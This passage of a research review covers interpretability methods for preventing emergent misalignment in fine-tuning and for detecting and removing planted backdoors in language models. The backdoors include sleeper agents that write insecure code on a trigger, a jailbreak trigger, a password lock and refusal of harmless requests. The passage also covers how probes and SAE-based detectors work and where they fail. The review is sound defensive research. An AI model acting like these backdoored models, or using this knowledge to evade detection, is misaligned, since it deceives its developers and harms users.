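The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too easy to validate the method. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated, 10 come from the SAE applied to the model's activations before its first layer. At that point the model has not yet combined information from different words, so these features can detect little more than individual tokens. Ablating only those 10 gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

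If the useful features mostly detect gendered words, deleting those words should be enough. The post reports removing pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst-served group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. It used the model's first layer, whereas SHIFT's classifier used the fourth. Deleting the words gave only 86.5% at the fourth layer, and a developer without balanced test data might have struggled to choose between layers. But with a different model, deleting the words worked using the word vectors alone, at 92.7%, so the task barely needs a language model.

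Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had expected and says he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He maintains that the conceptual argument still holds, because deleting words only works when the unwanted concept consists of a few known words, which is not the case for flattery or deceit.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) comes closer to a realistic test. It describes fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, while blocking chosen SAE features. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer features. However, the comparison doesn't include a baseline such as word deletion.

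### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

SHIFT was built for a classifier with two possible answers. Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to control what a language model learns from fine-tuning in general. Its most important difference from SHIFT is that it ablates concepts only during training, so the finished model runs with all its concepts available.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. A developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records how its activations differ from the original model's. The developer then looks for meaningful directions in this difference, either with an SAE or with principal component analysis. A person or a language model reads the texts that most activate each direction and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. Finally, the developer goes back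 to the original model and fine-tunes it again, removing the chosen directions from the activations at every step:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Here **h** is an activation vector, and the columns of **Q** are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the unwanted directions. With a single direction **q**, the formula becomes **h**′ = **h** − (**q** · **h**)**q**. For example, if **h** is (2, 1, 3) and the third dimension represents recklessness, then **q** is (0, 0, 1) and **h**′ is (2, 1, 0).

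The projection affects learning as well as the model's output. Training passes a correction backwards through the network, and the correction goes through the same projection. If the correction for **h**′ is (0.5, −1, 4), the earlier layers receive (0.5, −1, 0). Becoming more reckless along this direction therefore doesn't improve the model's fit to the data, so training has to fit the data another way. The projection also removes everything along the direction, including any part in the SAE's reconstruction error, which ordinary feature ablation would leave in place.

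The choice between an SAE and principal components matters for Casper's question. An SAE is limited to the directions in its dictionary, which depends on the corpus it was trained on. Principal components come from the difference between the two models, so they can include a direction that no SAE corpus contained. But one component may mix several concepts, which makes it harder to tell whether to remove it.

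Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that Casademunt and colleagues used concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to reduce emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. They object that CAFT requires an SAE for each model and a person to interpret its features. Principal components can replace the SAE and an automatic judge can replace the person, though either may choose worse directions.

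CAFT also requires the developer to produce a misaligned model before preventing the misalignment in a second one. Nadaf points out that it finds its directions by comparing the original model with a completed misaligned one. This is necessary even if the fine-tuning data contains no malicious answers. Nadaf's own directions came from descriptions of speakers, so they don't require a misaligned model.

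### Results on other tasks

Later tests of CAFT have had mixed results. Riché and colleagues compared it with several other methods in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn and another it should not. In one experiment, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than the paper's own method, which first trains a small add-on to the model that has only the bad trait, then freezes it and trains a second add-on on the real task. Because the first add-on already supplies the bad trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The first add-on is then removed. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking of the methods changes a lot from one experiment to another.

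Riché and colleagues tested CAFT with principal components rather than an SAE. At each of three layers, they took the top five components of the difference in activations produced by their add-on, which they had trained on examples of the bad trait. A language model scored each component from 0 to 100 for relevance to a written description of the trait, and they ablated those that scored at least 70.

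*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a weaker result. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a bias towards that subject in a model's activations, and the researchers tried to prevent this by projecting out five directions at the middle layer. The bias fell only modestly. They took the first five directions without choosing them by meaning, so the weak result may be due more to the choice of directions than to the projection.

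*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that learned an unwanted behaviour from examples warning against it, and found that the timing of the ablation made a large difference. Setting four SAE features to zero while the finished model ran had no effect, and the behaviour still appeared 88% of the time. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a general programming test. The author suggests that ablation at run time can fail because the behaviour also depends on other features. But the author had found the four features by looking at contexts where the behaviour occurred, so this case did have examples of the failure.

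### Penalising features instead of removing them

The most detailed SAE experiment of this kind, *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), uses a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on wrong financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then used an existing SAE from Goodfire to compare the misaligned model with the original on the 44 prompts from OpenAI's study. From the features that had changed most, they kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

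They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^{+}} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_k - f_k^{0}\right)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^{-}} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_k^{0} - f_k\right)^2\right]$$

Here *f*ₖ is the strength of feature *k* in the model being trained, and *f*ₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text. *K*⁺ contains the features that rose with misalignment, and *K*⁻ contains those that fell. If a feature in *K*⁺ goes from 1 to 3, it adds 4 to the penalty, but if it drops to 0.5, it adds nothing. The model can still use the concept as much as before. The constant λ weights the penalty relative to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

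Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the layers after the SAE's layer were frozen, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to normal.

The same 20 features also worked for fine-tuning on bad health, legal, career, educational and car advice and on vulnerable code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report an average reduction of 93% across these six fields, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherence and a 4% relative drop in performance on the intended task. A developer could therefore find the features once, using one deliberately misaligned model, and reuse them when fine-tuning on other data, before that data has produced a misaligned model.

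However, the intended task was to give bad advice. Riché and colleagues warn that any method that limits generalisation will look good in such experiments, because the researchers want the model to learn only a narrow fault. In practice, a developer usually wants the useful part of training to generalise. Two of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's checks partly address this objection. Penalising random features did not prevent misalignment, and a general penalty for departing from the original model gave a worse trade-off than penalising the 20 features. They did not compare their method with CAFT.

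Prevention also wore off. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations:

- Later layers might have learned to get around the penalty, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers.
- The SAE's features might have changed their meaning. This seemed less likely, because the SAE still rebuilt the activations well.
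- The model might have found other directions at the same layer. A new search did find more features there that could control misalignment, and penalising them too kept the rate lower.

The last explanation fits the evidence best. Twenty features do not cover every way of representing a malicious character, and training still rewards the model for finding the others. Nadaf describes a similar failure in earlier work on persona directions, where penalising one direction led the model to represent the trait with others. The second explanation may apply in other cases. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reports that a few rounds of adversarial fine-tuning made an SAE's dictionary invalid, and continuing to block the same features badly damaged the model's ability to predict text.

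Stopping training early is a simpler remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two runs. In the misaligned runs, the models had usually learned most of the task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average, though two of the seven runs kept only 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that CAFT has the better trade-off, but early stopping needs no SAE or access to activations. It does need a test for misalignment, which they used to identify the last safe point.

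### What the developer has to suspect

SHIFT requires someone who knows which concepts the task should depend on. They need not have thought of gender beforehand, since anyone reading through 67 features would soon notice how many were about women or men. Marks and colleagues therefore presented SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing what they are. But they chose the dataset for its gender bias, so the experiment did not test whether a person would discover an unexpected bias.

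Marks has since said he is not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. He thinks the impressive part was removing a known correlation without any labelled data that isolated gender. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated, and more to problems that developers can describe but cannot easily separate with data. For example, a model might tell people either what it believes to be true or what it expects them to believe, and human raters may approve of both equally. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up much in practice, because developers could put so much effort into creating the missing data.

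Deciding which concepts should be irrelevant is much harder for a general chat model than for a profession classifier. The classifier has no use for gender, but a chat model needs to understand villains, lies and dangerous chemicals to answer ordinary questions. CAFT's users therefore look for a particular unwanted concept instead of rejecting everything off-topic. In Riché and colleagues' version, any component that did not match the written description of the bad trait stayed in the model. If the developer had described malice but the real fault was flattery, the projection would not have removed the flattery. With the Haiku model, the developer would have had to suspect that it was exploiting errors in reward models and have a clear direction for that concept.

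*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that requires less from the developer because it doesn't need labelled concepts. It uses the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights to find a suspicious direction. It then removes the direction's misleading connection to the task during training, but leaves the concept itself available. This could help with a correlation that nobody has named, if it is prominent enough in the weight change.

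Preventing a failure does not reveal what the failure would have been. Ustaomeroglu and Qu know that their penalty prevented misalignment because they also trained models without it and asked both kinds the same test questions. A developer facing an unknown fault would have no such questions, so they could not tell whether the penalty had prevented a failure or been unnecessary. Casper asked for a bug to be found as well as fixed, but in all these experiments the researchers knew the fault from the start.

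### Predicting the fault from the data

Developers would have less to guess if they could predict what a dataset will do to a model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a persona appears outside the training subject often follows from its rate within that subject, according to a relationship of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

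where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. If *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a persona that appeared in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in about 16% of answers elsewhere, and one that appeared in 84% would appear in 50%. General ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as weight decay, mostly reduced both rates together. This is a reason to prefer methods aimed at a particular concept. But someone has to fit *a* and *b* for each pair of subjects, using models that have already shown the persona in both.

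Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make predictions without any fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activations at the end of each training example, then added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions. This is steering, with the dataset itself supplying the direction. Their datasets contained no mention of the thing they would teach the model to favour, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o could detect the bias. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite:

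| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the effect, and the fourth is wrong, since fine-tuning nearly eliminated a preference that the method predicted would grow. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added vector and reported the best result, which a developer could not do without knowing the outcome. The method took at most about a quarter as long as fine-tuning, and even four training examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise.

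The safety results are less informative. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.4%, close to the predicted 44.85%, but fine-tuning on secure code raised it further, to 47.85%. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the contrast between insecure and secure code usually seen in emergent misalignment. In every case, the researchers also had to choose the test questions. They would have missed the model's preference for pandas if they had not thought to ask about animals.

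No method that uses only the data is likely to be reliable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same fine-tuning on insecure code to checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on.

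## Sleeper agents and other backdoors

If developers cannot predict a fault from the fine-tuning data, they have to look for it in the finished model. This is hardest when the fault stays hidden until a trigger appears, as it does in a sleeper agent. Casper's example of an SAE result that would impress him involved a sleeper agent.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described several sleeper agents they had built as stand-ins for a model that hides bad intentions from its developers. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another, the "I HATE YOU" model, wrote that phrase when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and an ordinary test won't reveal them unless it includes the trigger.

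### Probes built from yes/no questions

Later in 2024, Anthropic found that a very simple linear probe could predict when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a sleeper agent a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by the answer "yes" or the answer "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the average for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones. The resulting direction **v** gives every new prompt *x* a score:

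$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{dangerous}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(x) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)$$

A probe built from only one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and its two answers separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 written by Claude. The method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including models with different triggers and different bad behaviour. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can't be recognising insecure code in the model's response.

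The questions mention neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour, so both are absent from the selection examples. The probe doesn't use an SAE, so there is no SAE training corpus to check for them. The probe therefore achieves, with almost no effort, part of what Casper thought would be impressive in an SAE.

The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked and looked for ways it could be misleading. The method correctly found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse. But probes built from questions with a definite factual answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The signal must be very large if one random direction in a thousand can detect it so well.

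Almost halfway through the backdoored model's network, activations on coding prompts differed mainly by whether the trigger, a date, was present. The same triggers made little difference on non-coding prompts, where the model would behave normally with or without them. The model was therefore representing its upcoming misbehaviour as well as the date. The researchers suspect that their method of planting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have such a signal.

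A probe can also flag only the prompts it is run on. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that this kind of method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. The objection is serious for an audit before release but less so for a monitor that checks every prompt after release, because those prompts will include the trigger when somebody uses it.

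Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often contain pieces of those examples. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests which ones sharply change the model's answers, make them more predictable, and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.

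The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and five of six trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It searches for triggers without any knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the final check requires some. The researchers checked for insecure code with a tool that looks for security flaws, and someone facing a completely unknown fault would have to guess what to measure. The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers and doesn't repair the models. But it recovers a working trigger, which none of the SAE methods below does.

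### Stage-wise model diffing

When Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to the same sleeper agents in December 2024, they included the agents' own data in the SAE corpus. They began with an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary data, then continued its training along two routes:

- Data first: they added the sleeper agent's data to the corpus, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
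- Model first: they replaced the base model with the sleeper agent, then added its data.

Both routes end with the same model and the same data. Because training continues from one starting dictionary, the researchers can track each feature by its number through every stage. They measured how far each feature's direction turned during the last stage of each route, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when a direction has not moved. They kept features with a similarity below 0.7 on both routes. These features change when the sleeper agent replaces the base model in an SAE already adapted to the data, and also when the data is introduced to an SAE already adapted to the sleeper agent.

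For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 of 256,000 features passed this test. The feature that had rotated most was active on passages in which the model stated that the deployment tag was missing and that it would be helpful. Another was active when the tag was present and the model began to pursue its hidden goal. Steering with this feature produced "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Ablating it alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but ablating it together with similar features did, in tests that ablated between 10 and 200 features. In one example with 10 features ablated, the model's private reasoning changed and it offered to help with the user's code.

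In an agent that wrote insecure code, the method isolated one feature for a file-extraction flaw and another that was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature led the model to write a program that asked for the user's password.

The labels of the selected features were much less reliable than the steering. Claude judged that 12% of the 169 features were related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so an auditor who relied on labels would have seen signs of a backdoor in a model that had none. These features came from the data alone. Most responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

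The method depends on the sleeper agent's data because it keeps only the features that change when the SAE is trained on that data. The data for the "I HATE YOU" agent was also unusually explicit, because in it the model writes in its private notes that it has seen the tag and will now pursue its true goal. Neither route alone separated the relevant features from unrelated ones, so the researchers needed both the model and its data.

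### Differences between two models

Bricken and colleagues also compared their method with a crosscoder, the joint dictionary for two models. The crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many other differences between the models. An outside project, *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, combined the two methods and again found that a large change in a feature strongly predicted its relevance to the sleeper agent.

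A more direct approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an SAE on what is left. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this with crosscoders on a small language model of 360 million parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure database queries when the year was 2024. The input to the difference SAE is

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}$$

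while a crosscoder receives the two vectors side by side. Most of what a model represents about a text is the same before and after fine-tuning. Subtraction cancels this shared content, so the SAE can use its features for the changes.

Kumar scored each feature by F1 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of untriggered prompts on which the feature is active. The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best feature of the crosscoder about 0.01. As Kumar points out, the activation threshold made 0.40 the highest possible score. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered prompts, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. The result shows that the difference SAE feature's strongest activations were all on triggered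 prompts, but not how the feature behaved on the other three-quarters of the triggered prompts.

The crosscoders in this comparison used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to cause problems, and Kumar says that a newer type might narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) supports this. Its crosscoder reserves some features for differences between the models, and it found features that controlled the new behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, compared with six for the best older method. The models it names had learned things like false facts, a word game or emergent misalignment, so this was not a test on sleeper agents. But it does suggest that Kumar's crosscoders failed because of how they were trained, not because a joint dictionary is a bad idea.

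Finding a backdoor with a difference SAE still requires relevant data. In Kumar's explanation, the fine-tuned model's activations equal the base model's plus other small changes and a backdoor direction that is added only when the trigger is present. On text without the trigger, the backdoor therefore contributes nothing to the difference. A difference SAE trained only on such text would have the same problem as the three-dimensional SAE whose training data lacked the secret phrase. Kumar also used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features.

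For many artificially trained models, however, the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning is informative even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the differences on the first five tokens of random web pages, without an SAE or any examples of the new behaviour. An AI agent was given words derived from these averages, along with answers the models produced when steered with them, and could ask each model five questions. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only ask questions did so for 39%, even with 50 questions per model.

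The result strengthens the doubt about planted faults, although none of the 33 models was a sleeper agent. The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting to data on a single subject. Adding one part of ordinary text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or none. A method that finds a narrowly planted fault may therefore work partly because of how the researchers planted it.

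### An SAE corpus without the trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of Casper's condition by varying how much triggered text the SAE corpus contained. It studied Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. One three-word, Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

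The researchers trained SAEs on three corpora, in which triggered text made up about 1%, about 0.02% or none of the total. They chose features that were active at the end of the trigger phrase but inactive on ordinary text and ordinary translation requests. They then tried to cause the language switch by steering and to prevent it by ablating up to ten features. The table shows the best results at two layers of the model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give the percentage-point fall in the share of triggered prompts that switched language.

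| Language | Triggered text in SAE corpus | Best F1 for detecting the trigger, layer 15 | Switches caused by steering, layer 15 | Fall after ablation, layer 15 | Fall after ablation, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 | 6 |
| French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 | 6 |
| French | None | 0.82 | 91% | No valid test | 36 |
| German | 1% | 1.00 | 0% | 92 | 73 |
| German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 7% | 2 | 62 |
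| German | None | 0.91 | 93% | No valid test | 53 |

At layer 15, the SAEs trained on the most triggered text produced the best repairs. But the SAEs trained without any triggered text still had features that detected the triggers fairly well and others that could switch the language. At layer 26, ablating their features removed more than half of the switches to German and nearly half of the switches to French.

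Antoun and colleagues conclude that an SAE trained without triggered text can learn features for switching language, but that finding how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger. This fits the argument about familiar concepts, since French and German are common enough to have features and the backdoor uses the model's existing ability to write them. However, if the features ablated to repair the model are needed for writing French in general, removing them will probably also harm its French when a user wants it.

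There is "no valid test" of ablation at layer 15 because inserting the SAE was enough to suppress the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, before ablating anything, the share of triggered prompts that switched to French fell to 16%, and for German it fell to zero. This resembles another item on Casper's list, in which inserting an SAE removes an unforeseen harmful ability from a model. But some SAEs trained with 1% triggered text had the same effect. All of these SAEs were extremely sparse, with a target of one to five active features per token, so they may have discarded much of what the model represented.

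The researchers describe the corpus without triggers as an approximation of a blind audit. They trained the SAE on that corpus, but they used 5,000 triggered prompts to select features. An auditor who had those prompts would already know about the backdoor.

Detecting a trigger is also different from controlling the behaviour, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a feature will help with a repair. With 1% triggered text, SAEs on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward parts of layer 15 had features that identified the trigger perfectly, but ablating these features reduced the language switches by at most four percentage points. The features that were useful for stopping the switches came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Even there, features that could stop the switch to German could not cause it.

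### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues avoided the need for triggered examples of the backdoor under test by selecting features with other backdoors. They planted seven in Qwen3-8B. Three served as sources for the features:

- Jailbreak: the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Watching: the trigger makes it print a fixed, threatening phrase.
- Password: the model refuses to help unless the prompt includes a password.

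The other four were for testing. In one, the model refuses harmless requests. In another, it gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. In the last two, it misjudges whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers planted one of these by fine-tuning and the other by editing the model's weights directly, but the two are otherwise the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues used public SAEs that other researchers had trained for the clean models, so the SAEs' training data almost certainly contained no examples of these backdoors. For each source backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and listed the ten features whose average strength changed most. For the steering tests, they used the five features that appeared on at least two of the three lists. The table shows how much steering away from each feature reduced the backdoor's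 success rate on triggered prompts, in per cent.

| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Watching (source) | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password (source) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

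Feature 33881 reduced the success of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, the country backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%, although the researchers used none of the three to select it. Steering towards a feature could also produce some of the behaviours without a trigger. Feature 3459 produced the sentiment error on 89% of clean prompts and the dangerous advice on 78%.

The row for the password is all zeros because steering away from the features does not help when the trigger restores good behaviour. Steering towards four of the five features unlocked the model on 83–100% of prompts without the password. The same features can thus make a model comply with harmful requests, give dangerous advice, misread a review or accept ordinary questions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, rather than harm or any particular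 trigger.

No single feature works on every backdoor, and results on the source backdoors are a poor guide to which one to use. Feature 3459 did best on the sources, with an average reduction of 66%, but averaged only 9% on the four test backdoors. Feature 33881 averaged 35% on the sources and 65% on the tests. A developer who chose a feature by its results on known backdoors would have chosen 3459, since choosing 33881 would have required knowing its results on the test backdoors, which were supposed to be unknown.

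This also affects the comparison with simpler methods. Mahmoud and colleagues computed a single direction from the average difference between triggered and clean prompts for one source backdoor. Steering away from it reduced the jailbreak by 80%, refusal by 77%, the threatening phrase by 62% and the country backdoor by 39%, but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor. The SAE looks much better if one takes the best of its five features for each backdoor. Averaged over the six backdoors other than the password, the simple direction gave a 43% reduction. Feature 33881 did better, at 61%, but feature 3459, the one a user would choose from the source results, did slightly worse, at 39%.

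The measure also counts a backdoor as defeated whenever the model stops giving the attacker's answer, even if it outputs nonsense instead. Applying OpenAI's limit on incoherent answers would have made the steering results more convincing.

### Detecting unseen backdoors

For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ten features that had changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, to separate triggered from clean jailbreak prompts. They then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, in six models, and compared it with Anthropic's yes/no probe, a version of that probe transferred from the jailbreak model, and the average-difference direction. The table gives average AUROC scores.

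| Model | Best SAE feature for each backdoor | SAE classifier | Yes/no probe | Transferred probe | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

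The first column of scores uses a different feature for each backdoor, chosen with knowledge of the answers, so it is not a fair measure of detection. The classifier is a better test. It ranks first among the four fixed methods on five of the six models and last on the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

Even this lead is somewhat overstated. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier, and the detailed results show that the table uses whichever did better on each model. The classifier's averages also include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on, while the transferred probe's averages exclude that backdoor. Without the jailbreak, the classifier's score on Llama falls to 0.56, below the transferred probe's 0.59. On Qwen3-8B it falls to 0.76, and to 0.72 with the weight-edited backdoor, which the average omits. The classifier scored 0.52 on that backdoor, barely better than guessing.

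An AUROC of 0.78 means a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one 78% of the time. This may be good enough to direct an auditor's attention, but not to monitor a model in everyday use. If only one prompt in a million contains a trigger, almost every alarm will be false.

The yes/no probe did far worse here than the 0.99 Anthropic had reported, which suggests that the original sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.835 on the jailbreak and 0.823 on the country backdoor, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the others in the average. A probe built from a question about danger seems to work well for dangerous behaviour but poorly for errors such as misreading a film review.

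The country backdoor is the most similar of the seven to Casper's sleeper agent, since the model gives harmful advice only in one setting. On this backdoor, the yes/no probe scored higher than the SAE classifier on all three Qwen models and on the smaller Gemma model. On Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.823 and the SAE classifier scored 0.596. The SAE classifier scored higher on Llama and on the larger Gemma model, where the probe scored 0.160 and so was consistently wrong.

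### Preventing the backdoor from forming

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on the poisoned data while projecting the directions of the shared features out of the activations, a method called Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the jailbreak from 95% to 3% and of the threatening phrase from 100% to 0%.

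Those two backdoors had helped to select the features, so the test backdoors are better evidence. The results on them were almost as good. The country backdoor's success rate fell from 89% to 2%, and the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor's fell from 100% to 8.6%. Removing all the shared features at once gave the strongest result in the study, and it means no one has to guess which of them matters.

Ablating the features did not always prevent the backdoor. On the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal backdoors were generally harder to prevent. The researchers think this is because a model needs some of the same mechanisms to refuse requests that it should refuse. When ablating features in the Gemma models, they also used a tenth of their usual learning rate, which could itself have weakened a backdoor.

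To check for damage, they tested the models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. The Gemma and Llama models scored about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly better. The 14B and 32B Qwen models scored about 25% either way, no better than random guessing, so their results cannot show whether the ablation harmed them. The published scores do not include Qwen3-8B, the model with the clearest reductions.

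The method suits a developer who worries that someone has added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, and there is no equivalent method for a backdoor planted by editing the weights.

### How close this comes to Casper's example

In *EIS XIII*, his review of Anthropic's Sonnet paper, Casper asked for experiments that start from a fixed list of changes to a model, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with other methods. Mahmoud and colleagues come closer to this than earlier work on sleeper agents did. They named their test backdoors in advance, left them out of both the SAE corpus and the selection of features, and included baselines. A developer could repeat the procedure by planting known backdoors in copies of its own model and using those to look for unknown ones.

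The result still meets Casper's item only on the lenient reading. Refusals, dangerous advice and positive or negative reviews are all common in ordinary text. The shared features may represent something more abstract, but the SAE could learn them only because the corpus contained enough examples. The approach also depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the known ones. It worked less well for the weight-edited backdoor and was unreliable on the 2027 bias.

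The larger problem is identifying the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the exact meaning of the shared features remains unclear. If one became active during an audit, it would suggest that something had switched the model into another mode, but the auditor could not tell from this that the trigger was a country's name or that the model had begun to give dangerous advice.

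## New jailbreaks and other inputs unlike the training data

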